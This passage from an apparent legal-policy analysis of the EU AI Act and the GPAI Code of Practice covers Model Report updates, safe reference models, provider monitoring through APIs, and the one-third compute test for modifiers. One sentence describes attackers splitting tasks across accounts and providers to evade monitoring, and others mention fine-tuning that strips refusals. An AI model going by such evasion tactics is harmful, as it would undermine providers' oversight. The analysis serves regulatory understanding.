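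The Code sets no deadline for a full reassessment. It does treat 20 business days as enough for most single evaluations, and it calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A provider could therefore probably defend taking one or two months for a full reassessment, but not half a year. Counting the time from when the provider becomes aware also seems to reward it for not looking. The monitoring duty limits this incentive, because a provider that overlooked a widely discussed tool may have broken Measure 3.5 even if it complied with Measure 7.6.

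The AI Office gets access to the new report within five business days after the provider's management signs it off, but it does not approve updates. The provider can take up to 15 business days longer to give access if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith.

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months, whether or not anything has happened. It can skip this if any of three conditions holds:

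- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk identified.

The first condition doesn't cover use or integrations, so a provider could claim the exception for an unchanged model even after thousands of companies had connected it to new systems. The AI Office could respond that access to tools is an affordance, so the model's affordances had changed. An older model also leaves the six-monthly cycle once newer ones overtake it, even if most customers still use it. After that, only the event-based grounds apply.

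### Models that are similarly safe or safer

A provider has little reason to repeat the full assessment for a version that is less capable than one it has already assessed. Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code therefore lets the provider compare the new version with a "safe reference model". For such comparisons, the Code treats each version as a separate model.

A reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the model well, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass three tests:

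1. After identifying the new model's risks, the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the risk in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that it has increased.

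The comparison is separate for each risk, so a model can pass on biological weapon risks and fail on cyberattack risks. A quantised version will often pass, but the provider should check that quantisation has not weakened the model's refusals.

If a model passes, the provider does not have to obtain independent external evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the provider is also exempt from the six-monthly update. It must still write the report, justify the comparison in it and monitor the model.

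The second test is the weakest. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so two models could score the same on a lightweight benchmark but perform very differently when an attacker lets them run for 50 million tokens. The third test covers this difference only if the provider knows about it. However, Appendix 2 requires a wider safety margin where information is uncertain.

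A reference model can also lose its status, for example after an incident. The provider relying on it then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it had skipped. That is a long time if the reference lost its status because its risks turned out to be unacceptable.

### Example: the provider adds computer use

The Californian developer's model has been available for four months as a chatbot and through an API. The developer now wants to add computer use, which lets the model read a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard. This may require little extra training, but additional tools are grounds for an update. Because the change is deliberate, the developer must finish its assessment before releasing it.

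The provider starts by identifying any new risk scenarios that computer use creates. For instance, a criminal could have the model operate programs that offer no API, such as a water utility's control software. Evaluators then test the model with computer use enabled, following the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. If the results put the model in a higher risk tier, the provider needs the safeguards it has assigned to that tier, and it might offer the feature only to vetted customers at first. The similarly-safe route is unlikely to help, since the new version has different affordances and probably new risk scenarios.

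The developer must assess the feature before trying it on European customers. The Act's definition of making a model available, which the European Commission quotes in the Guidelines, covers any supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A small beta test with selected customers would probably meet that definition.

The developer could have done most of this work earlier. If it was already planning computer use before the first release, it had to include the feature in its tests then. A sound result from those tests would still apply, provided the finished feature resembled the planned one.

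### Example: an outside group publishes scaffolding

In the earlier safety-margin example, the risk tier was set at 50% of a list of attack tasks, the model completed 35%, and the margin was 10 points. Suppose that three months after release, a university group publishes scaffolding that lets the same model complete 63%.

The developer had nothing to assess in advance, so it first has to notice the group's result. If the group puts its code in a public repository and its result on a leaderboard, ordinary monitoring should find both within days. The developer then needs to check the result, ideally by running the scaffolding itself. The group may have counted a task as solved when any one of many attempts succeeded, or the tasks may have leaked into the model's training data.

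If the result holds up, the developer has grounds for an update even though the model's weights have not changed. Findings that show the earlier assessment to be materially inaccurate are a separate ground for an update, so the objection that only the measurement has improved, and not the model's capabilities, would be weak.

A much smaller gain, of 5 points, would also be enough to reach the tier. The developer could release the model because 35 + 10 is less than 50, and scaffolding that adds 5 points brings the total to 50. The developer would find it hard to justify a smaller margin on the grounds that better scaffolding leaves less hidden ability to allow for, because an outsider has just shown that the first estimate was too low.

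Under Measure 4.2, the developer may keep offering a model that has reached the tier only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. If it offers the model through an API, it can act quickly, for instance by filtering attack requests or vetting customers who need hacking abilities, but it cannot apply these measures to weights it has already published. The Code sets no separate deadline for deciding whether the risks are acceptable, so attackers could use the new scaffolding while the developer is still running its evaluations. A cautious developer would introduce temporary safeguards as soon as it had confirmed the result.

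The developer may also point out that its competitors' models are just as dangerous with the same scaffolding. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk when competitors release potentially unsafe systems. According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards. The competitors may also have to update their reports if the scaffolding works with their models.

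### What the provider can see through an API

A provider that runs the model on its own servers has access to the prompts, the answers, the model's tool calls and the results the customer's software returns. From these it can often tell whether a customer is running an agent with a terminal, how many tokens the agent uses, and whether a new kind of scaffolding is spreading across accounts. The Code suggests privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis.

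Activity outside the API is much harder to track. When the Munich company's claims program requests a payment, the developer may see the request but not whether a clerk has to approve it. Two products can send almost identical requests even though one only drafts letters and the other also mails them. Attackers can also divide a task among several accounts or companies' models, so each provider receives only harmless-looking pieces.

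The provider depends on other people for the rest of its information. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell downstream modifiers, downstream providers and users how to report serious incidents. The recitals also mention agreements to share risk information along the value chain, but the Code binds only its signatories and cannot force a customer to describe its product. Measure 10.1 therefore requires a detailed account of how AI systems integrate the model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". The AI Office now has its own reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler, so it may sometimes learn of a problem before the model's provider does.

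Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI monitors its models after launch through automated classifiers, human review and investigations. It may also learn of incidents from users, regulators, the press and its own review of activity outside its platform. For harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, OpenAI considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing before it. The company therefore relies heavily on monitoring for one of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess before release.

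### Reassessment in practice in 2026

Providers send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so the public mainly sees their frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May 2026, and it also serves as the public summary that the Code calls for. The framework's rules on updates are looser than the Code's in several places.

| Point | The Code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations that can prompt an update | Integrations into AI systems in general | Integrations into OpenAI's own systems, given as an example |
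| Every six months | Send an updated report unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, tendencies or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Lighter evaluations | Carried out throughout the lifecycle at justified trigger points | Possible "from time to time" |

Read literally, OpenAI's text would let the company skip a six-monthly update after a model gained new tools, as long as the model's capabilities had not materially changed. Its examples of grounds for an update do not include scaffolding built by others, but the list is not exhaustive, and the full framework that goes to the AI Office may be stricter. OpenAI also treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolding keeps improving. A company that holds this view has good reason to test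 again when better scaffolding appears.

Other companies revised their documents in the same months. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, published on a researcher's own website, dates version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework to 17 April 2026. It also notes that Anthropic updated its February Risk Report on 26 May, the day a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Updating a risk report after three months looks much like what Measure 7.6 requires, but the dates don't show whether a change in the models prompted the update. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other regulatory requirements.

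The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more direct test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office as well as to the public. They consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. Under the Code, a serious incident involving the model or a similar one is also a reason to update the Model Report. Other developers with comparable agents therefore had reason to check whether their justifications still held.

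Outsiders cannot easily judge how well providers do this. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings on biological risk, before and after release. It also criticises uneven attention to trusted-access programmes, which typically give vetted users abilities that the provider withholds from the public. If a provider starts such a programme after release and it materially changes the model's risk, the Code's stricter deadline should apply, because opening the programme is a deliberate change by the provider.

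## When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

A company may change another developer's model so much that the original provider can no longer reasonably be held responsible for the result. According to Recital 97 of the AI Act, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Neither the recital nor any article specifies when a modified model becomes a new one.

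Under Section 3.2 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Section numbers are the safest way to cite these passages because the internal references in the July 2025 text do not match its paragraph numbers. For example, the text refers to the one-third criterion as paragraph 60, but it is in paragraph 63.

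### What counts as a significant change

The Commission does not want everyone who modifies a model to become its provider. In support, it cites the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

A significant change in any one of the three properties is enough, even if the change is a loss. Suppose a firm trains a model so heavily on X-ray reports that it can do nothing else. The model's generality has changed significantly, but the result is no longer a general-purpose model, so Chapter V does not apply to it. The AI Office's April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, included an explicit exception for this case. The final text omits the exception and relies on the definition of a general-purpose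 model.

The modifier must also place the modified model on the market under its own name, because that is part of the Act's definition of a provider. A new name alone does not seem to be enough. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4 under its own brand and was unsure whether this made it a model provider. The company had only written prompts and connected the chatbots to its customers' documents, and it concluded that it was not a model provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, suggests that a licensee may become responsible by selling a modified model under its own name, even below the one-third threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the words "only if" in Section 3.2.

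The Guidelines contain ten worked examples of what is and is not a general-purpose model, but none of a significant change, so in practice modifiers will rely mostly on the compute criterion. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customising a model from light to heavy: prompts and settings, then document search and custom chatbots, then fine-tuning and distillation. Only fine-tuning and distillation involve training, so a company that uses only the other methods uses no training compute.

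Still, the criterion is only a sign of a significant change. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, calls the significant change "the core materiality test" and the one-third figure a "rule of thumb". The Commission also uses the term "indicative criterion" for the 10^23 FLOP test in Section 2.1, where it explicitly allows exceptions in both directions. Section 3.2 doesn't mention exceptions, but its criterion probably works the same way. A modifier above a third could try to show that little has changed, and the AI Office could find a significant change below a third, a possibility that Endal and colleagues also raise.

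The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. This answer omits the significant-change test and the fallback thresholds for modifiers who do not know the original compute. A reader could conclude that anything below a third is safe, although the next answer adds that each case still needs its own assessment. The FAQ of the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service for companies, is more accurate because it gives the full test, calls the one-third criterion indicative and explains the fallback thresholds.

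### Why the threshold is a share of the original compute

The Commission expects a model modified with this much compute to differ enough from the original to justify each of a provider's duties. Authorities and downstream companies may need to know about the change, so the modifier should document it. A modification of this size has probably also used a lot of data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content. The Commission also thinks the original provider of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how such a modification would change that risk. These reasons explain why there should be a threshold, but the Guidelines give no calculation for setting it at a third rather than, say, a quarter or a half.

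The choice of a relative threshold has a clearer basis. Training a large model on a given text takes more compute than training a small one on the same text. A fixed limit would therefore catch modifiers of large models sooner, even if they had done the same thing. With a relative threshold, the number of parameters cancels out:

share of original compute = (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

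Someone who does ordinary fine-tuning of all of a model's weights becomes its provider if they train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission wants to treat models equally regardless of their number of parameters, and to avoid discouraging people from modifying small ones.

But the rule can treat models of similar size differently, because some developers train on far more text than others. Annex A.3 of the Guidelines includes anonymous examples of a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion. If a firm trained each on the same 5 trillion new tokens, it would use 42% of the original compute for the first but 14% for the second, so it would meet the criterion only for the first.

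The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and it may change its approach as technology and the market evolve. The Service Desk FAQ still contained the same assessment in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments to the Act, lists no amendments that concern modifiers.

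### Who modifies the model when fine-tuning runs through an API

Section 3.2 applies only to someone who is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf. If the Lyon firm downloads a model's weights and trains them on its own machines, it is clearly the modifier. Hiring a contractor to run the training would probably not change that, because under Section 3.1 a company that has a model developed for it and places that model on the market is the provider.

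When the firm fine-tunes through the Californian developer's API, it is less clear who the provider of the modified model is. Control over the weights, the factor the Commission mentions in its footnote to Section 3.2, suggests that it is the developer, which stores the new weights and can delete them.

Other factors may suggest that the customer is the provider. In the Service Desk FAQ, the European Commission notes that whoever trains a model may not be the party in charge of its development contractually, economically or technically. It wants to assess case by case under whose authority the training takes place. A contract that gave the Lyon firm exclusive rights to the fine-tuned model and the final say over its training would strengthen the argument that the firm had the model developed for it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*,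 an undated summary of a Commission FAQ, mentions the level of modification and "operational control over the resulting system" as relevant to who has which duties.

Who counts as the modifier rarely matters for the Lyon firm, because customers who fine-tune through an API usually use a tiny fraction of the original compute. It matters more for the developer. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is part of its own model's lifecycle under Section 2.2, and the one-third criterion does not apply. The developer then has to cover that version in its risk assessment before release. If the customer is the modifier, the developer can respond to the change afterwards.

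Control over the weights seems the better test for most API services. A developer that holds the weights can examine the fine-tuned version with and without safeguards and switch it off if something goes wrong. The test works less well when a developer installs a locked copy of the model on a customer's servers, because the customer has the machines but cannot read the weights. The parties may then have to settle in their contract who controls the weights.

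### How to count the compute

Annex A.1 of the Guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, mainly training runs. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute, which also includes compute used for other activities that improve the model's capabilities.

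| Activity | Part of cumulative compute? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples that the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
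| Evaluations and attacks that only look for weaknesses | No |
| Research that helps only through the lessons people draw from it | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. If a modifier has a model generate 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and trains on the best 10, the modifier counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best 10.

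A modifier who distills a large parent model counts the compute used to generate the parent's answers, unless those answers are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the parent. Distillation therefore uses little compute by the Commission's measure. If a firm fine-tunes a small open-weight model on a large model's answers, the relevant original model is presumably the small one, since that is the model whose weights the firm changes.

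Averaging the weights of two models takes very little computation, but the merge can count as a large modification because cumulative compute includes all the training behind both models. Suppose a firm merges a systemic-risk model with a second model whose separate training took half as much compute. If the second model's training counts as the modification, the modification amounts to 50% of the first model's training compute, even though the merge took only a few minutes. A firm merging models without systemic risk could argue that only parameter updates count and that it has not trained anything. Annex A.1 does not settle this. If the second model is a fine-tuned copy of the first, it would make sense to count only the fine-tuning, because counting the shared pre-training again would make every such merge look like a very large modification.

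The modifier can estimate compute with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, which suits large "dense" models that use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, it can count the operations in each training step. It can also start from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so training with less precise numbers does not lower a modifier's total. The modifier may use an estimate it believes is accurate to within 30%, but it must document its assumptions. The AI Office's April draft was stricter and presumed approximations to be valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

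### Worked example: a model with 70 billion parameters

Suppose the Californian developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below 10^25 FLOP, so the Act does not presume that this general-purpose model has systemic risk. A third of the total is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The table below compares this with two smaller figures: the fallback threshold and the compute for the Lyon firm's fine-tune on 100 million tokens of insurance documents. The last column uses the Commission's assumptions from an example in Annex A.3, which are Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed.

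| | FLOP | Tokens, if all weights are trained | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 15 trillion | 3.5 million |
| One third | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | 1.2 million |
| Fallback threshold | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion | 19,000 |
| Lyon firm's fine-tune | 4.2 × 10^19 | 100 million | 24 |

The Lyon firm uses about 0.0007% of the original compute and would have to repeat the work about 50,000 times to reach a third. To meet the criterion in a single project, it would need 1,000 chips for about seven weeks and a third as much text as the developer collected for the whole model. Few companies adapting a model to a specialist field have a reason to train on that scale. Companies that continue a model's general training, for instance to teach it several new languages, are more likely to meet the criterion.

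Techniques such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, usually need less compute per token than full fine-tuning. A modifier using them could train on more text before reaching a third of the original model's training compute.

The 30% margin is irrelevant to the Lyon firm but could matter to a modifier near the threshold. Suppose a company estimates that its modification used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 29% of the original model's compute. If the company's true compute is 30% above its estimate and the developer's is 30% below, the true share is 53%. With the opposite errors, it is 15%. If both estimates can be off by 30%, only an estimated share below about 18% is certain to be under a third. A company with an estimate between 18% and 33% has a reason to get a better figure for the original model.

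### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier can use a fallback threshold only if it cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The fallback is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if the original model does not have systemic risk, and a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if it does.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is about 63 times the fallback threshold. A modifier that trained the model on 100 billion tokens would use well under a third of the original compute, but would exceed the fallback threshold, which applies if it doesn't know the original compute. It therefore has a strong incentive to find or ask for the number of training tokens, which developers sometimes publish, so that it can estimate that compute. The number of parameters is easy to find when the weights are public.

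The Act does not make this search especially easy. In its FAQ, the European Commission lists compute among the information that a provider must document for the authorities, but not among the information that downstream companies must receive, which includes the architecture, the number of parameters and information about the training data. Endal and colleagues, who work on compliance for companies that use AI, also expect modifiers to struggle to estimate compute without the original provider's help. The 30% margin helps, but a modifier that knows only the number of parameters could be wrong by a factor of ten.

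For a model with systemic risk, the gap is usually smaller. Suppose the original training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The relative threshold is a third of that, 1.3 × 10^25, which is four times the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24. It is also above the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch has systemic risk. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model without meeting the criterion, although training a new model with that much compute would have made it the provider of a systemic-risk model. The AI Office would have good reason to examine such a modification under the general test.

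The fallback can also be higher than a third of the original model's training compute if the Commission has designated a smaller model as having systemic risk. For a designated model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but a modifier with no information about the training compute could use up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DEKRA's *General Purpose AI Models and EU AI Act*, an overview by a testing and certification company, wrongly gives the fallback thresholds for modifiers as 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Those are the thresholds for the models themselves, and the fallbacks are a third of each. A modifier who relied on the overview could use almost three times the fallback compute without realizing they had exceeded it.

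### What changed from the April 2025 draft

The general rule in the April draft used fixed figures, like those that now serve as fallbacks. The AI Office proposed to presume that a modifier was a provider if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, which the Office then set at 10^22 FLOP.

| Point | April 2025 draft | July 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Original model without systemic risk | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | A third of the original compute; fallback 3.3 × 10^22 |
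| Original model with systemic risk | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of the original compute; fallback 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Legal effect | Presumption that the modifier is a provider | Indicative criterion for a significant change |
| Modification that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP in total | Modifier presumed to be a provider of a systemic-risk model, if it knew or should have known the original compute | No specific rule |
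| Large changes by the original provider | Could create a distinct model | Always part of the same model |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the draft's limit equaled about 8 billion tokens of fine-tuning. The final limit is 5 trillion, more than 600 times higher. For any original model above 10^23 FLOP without systemic risk, the change raised the limit at least tenfold.

The draft referred to a third of "the training compute threshold for the original model", which was easy to misread. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, took this to mean a third of the original model's compute and concluded that the threshold had not changed. Someone who relies on an accurate summary of the draft may instead treat a fixed figure as the general rule, when it is now only the fallback.

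In April, the AI Office wrote that, as of that date, it assumed no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. The Commission also dropped this assumption in the July text, which states only that few modifications may meet the criterion.

### Cases the Guidelines do not settle

The Guidelines do not discuss the following three cases. The answers given here are inferred from the wording of Section 3.2 and the annex, and the AI Office or the Court of Justice could decide differently.

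#### A modification that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification uses 31% of the original training compute, just below a third, but it brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Annex A.1 supports adding the two figures, because cumulative compute includes the training behind any weights that a developer starts from.

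The April draft would have made this company a provider of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed that risk, since the original provider had no duty to do so. The final Guidelines omit the rule without explaining why. If the company is not a provider, nobody has to notify the Commission of the modified model.

The company could argue that the Commission deliberately removed the rule and that its modification is below a third. The AI Office could reply that a significant change in systemic risk is enough under the main test, and that the model has moved from the lower tier to the higher one. The AI Office's argument seems stronger here, because the Act's own presumption applies to the modified model whatever the Guidelines say about modifiers. It would be weaker for a model trained with 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP, which a modification of less than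 1% could take past the threshold without noticeably changing what the model can do. That may be one reason the Commission removed the rule.

This gap affects only models originally trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to a smaller amount would not bring the total past 10^25. Anyone modifying such a model would be wise to contact the AI Office before release.

#### Several modifications in a row

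Suppose three companies modify the 70-billion-parameter model one after another, each using 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% of the developer's original compute. Together they add 90% of the developer's compute, but none of them meets the one-third criterion. This is true whether "original model" means the developer's version or the version each company received, because at least as much compute went into the received version as into the developer's.

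Section 3.2 does not provide for adding together modifications by independent companies. The AI Office could assess each change under the general test, but it might find that none was significant on its own. However, the second company's modification brings the total compute above 10^25 FLOP, so that company is in the position described above. It may not know this if the first company has not published its compute.

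The second company can still check the one-third criterion without the first company's compute figure. If it knows how much compute the developer used and stays below a third of that amount, it is also below a third of the larger total. It needs the first company's figure only to find out whether the model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

If one company makes all three changes, the argument for adding them together is much stronger. Orrick notes that the Guidelines do not address successive changes by the same modifier, but it advises companies to keep a running total because the Commission emphasises responsibility over a model's whole lifecycle. If the changes were counted separately, a company could avoid the criterion by dividing one training run into several parts. The same reasoning should apply to parts done by paid contractors, because they act on the company's behalf.

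#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute, and the modifier may discard most of them.

Whether the compute used to generate attempts counts depends on whether the model has systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. Generating an attempt does not change any parameters, although the training that follows depends on it. Annex A.1 discusses generated data only in the part about cumulative compute, which suggests that compute for generating attempts does not belong in the narrower count. For a model with systemic risk, the attempts look much like private synthetic data, and the modifier should count the compute used to generate all of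 them, including the discarded ones.

The difference can decide the result. Suppose a company has the 70-billion-parameter model generate 20 trillion tokens of attempts and trains it on 4 trillion of them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6:

generation: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

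The company has used 27% of the original compute if only training counts, and 71% if generation counts too. The token numbers are invented, and a real project might have a very different balance between training and generation.

The narrower reading fits the text better for this model, so the company probably does not meet the one-third criterion. But it must use the cumulative count to check whether the modified model has systemic risk, and that total is at least 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. It may also have to include the compute used to run a model that scores the attempts, because Annex A.1 excludes only the training of such a model, and its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the modified model's capabilities.

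## Modifications below the one-third threshold

Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seem to be modified versions of other models. Under the Commission's Guidelines, the people who made these versions are normally not model providers, so Articles 53 and 55 do not apply to them.

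Other parts of the Act may still apply. A company that builds a modified model into an AI system has to follow the rules for AI systems, which do not depend on training compute. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company whose human resources department runs a few job applicants through ChatGPT becomes the provider of a high-risk system without training anything, because it has put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The high-risk rules for hiring will not apply until December 2027. Such cases can be hard to recognise because, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems are harder to determine than those of other systems.

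Some modifications fall outside the high-risk rules. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech and offers it as a chatbot, which is not a high-risk system. If only original providers had duties under Chapter V, nobody would have to do the safety work that Article 55 normally requires, since the original provider did not do the fine-tuning. They use this example to argue that the Act must cover some modifiers. The Commission agrees that it does, but fine-tuning on hate speech would use a tiny share of the original compute, so it would fall below the threshold. The gap remains unless the AI Office finds that a modification below the threshold is a significant change, or the original provider is responsible for what others do with its model.

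### What the original provider should foresee

In the Guidelines, the European Commission gives those who make large modifications their own Article 55 duties, partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such modifications would change systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider can foresee the effect of smaller modifications and should include them in its own risk assessment.

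The Commission does not draw that conclusion, which does not strictly follow. If nobody can predict the effect of a large modification, a small one may be just as unpredictable. A better argument is that when the modifier is not a provider, only the original provider has Article 55 duties for the model, and the Commission probably did not mean to leave the risk unassessed.

The Act's definition of systemic risk gives firmer support. It includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" that can spread across the value chain, which includes companies that fine-tune models. On this reading, the original provider must consider any foreseeable harm from a customer's fine-tune, whatever share of compute the customer uses. But this also means that foreseeability doesn't depend on the one-third threshold. A provider may be unable to foresee an unusual modification that uses 0.01% of the original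 compute, and may easily foresee one that uses 40% if it has discussed the project with the modifier.

The definition also limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the hate-speech example, the original provider could point out that much weaker models can write hate speech too. The AI Office might reply that a more capable model is also more persuasive, but the provider would have an arguable case.

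Before release, signatories of the Code have to test for only some of the modifications below the one-third threshold. The tests cover integrations that the provider plans or knows from similar models, and anything a misuse actor in one of its risk scenarios could do. Suppose a start-up invents a fine-tuning method that uses 5% of the original compute and makes a model much better at finding software flaws. If no misuse actor in the provider's scenarios could do the same, the provider may have no duty to test for it before release. It would have to reassess the model only after learning of the result.

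Providers may also be unable to test for such changes. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider a parallel with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, under which a change that the provider foresaw and covered in its initial assessment does not count as a substantial modification. A model provider could in theory do something similar by calculating how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon, because with deep learning, providers generally can't be sure of anticipating a change before they see the new data.

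The original provider does not need to know a customer's data to foresee that fine-tuning may stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. It can test a version that never refuses and see what that version does. But to foresee a new ability in a specialised field, it might need data that only the customer has. Often the best it can do then is leave a wider safety margin. Under the foreseeability argument, the original provider's task is therefore fairly clear when modifiers weaken safeguards but vague when they add capabilities.

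### Tools and scaffolding use no training compute

According to the Code, tools, scaffolding and inference compute can change a model's systemic risk. None of them uses training compute, so they can never meet the one-third criterion, however large their effect. If the Munich company from the earlier example writes scaffolding that doubles a model's success rate at hacking, it has used 0% of the original training compute.

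The general test in Section 3.2 of the Guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes capabilities or systemic risk. It may not fill this gap, because it applies only to someone who modifies the model, and the Guidelines define neither "model" nor "modification". The European Commission distinguishes modification from integration when it writes that downstream actors may modify a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", which suggests that adding tools alone does not count as modification.

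In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried to establish where an AI model ends and the wider system begins. They screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's work. Successive OECD versions made the boundary less clear. In 2019, for example, the OECD defined a model as a representation of a system's environment, but by 2024 the term also covered almost any function that turns inputs into outputs.

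Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. Pacchiardi and colleagues divide techniques in much the same way. The table below combines the two classifications and adds the training compute each change would need.

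| Change | Changes the model or the system? | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts at a task, keeping the best answer | System | None |
| New system prompt, or search in a company's documents | System | None |
| Tools, memory and scaffolding | System | None |
| Removing an input or output filter | Usually the system; possibly the model if the filter has trained parameters | None |
| Quantisation or pruning (removing parts of the network) | Model | Little or none |
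| Adding a small trained adapter, as in LoRA | Model | Usually small |
| Fine-tuning all weights | Model | Depends on the number of tokens |

Williams and colleagues, by contrast, count scaffolding as a modification because they are interested in everyone who can increase a model's risk.

The narrower definition at least explains the mismatch. The Guidelines cover who has made a new model, while the Code covers how dangerous a model could become in use, and a tool can change that danger without creating a new model. The result is still awkward because the company that knows most about the scaffolding has no duty to assess the systemic risk it creates. Sun and colleagues think lawmakers should handle such cases by explicitly extending a law's scope rather than stretching the word "model". If the EU followed that advice, it would write a separate rule for companies that build powerful agents.

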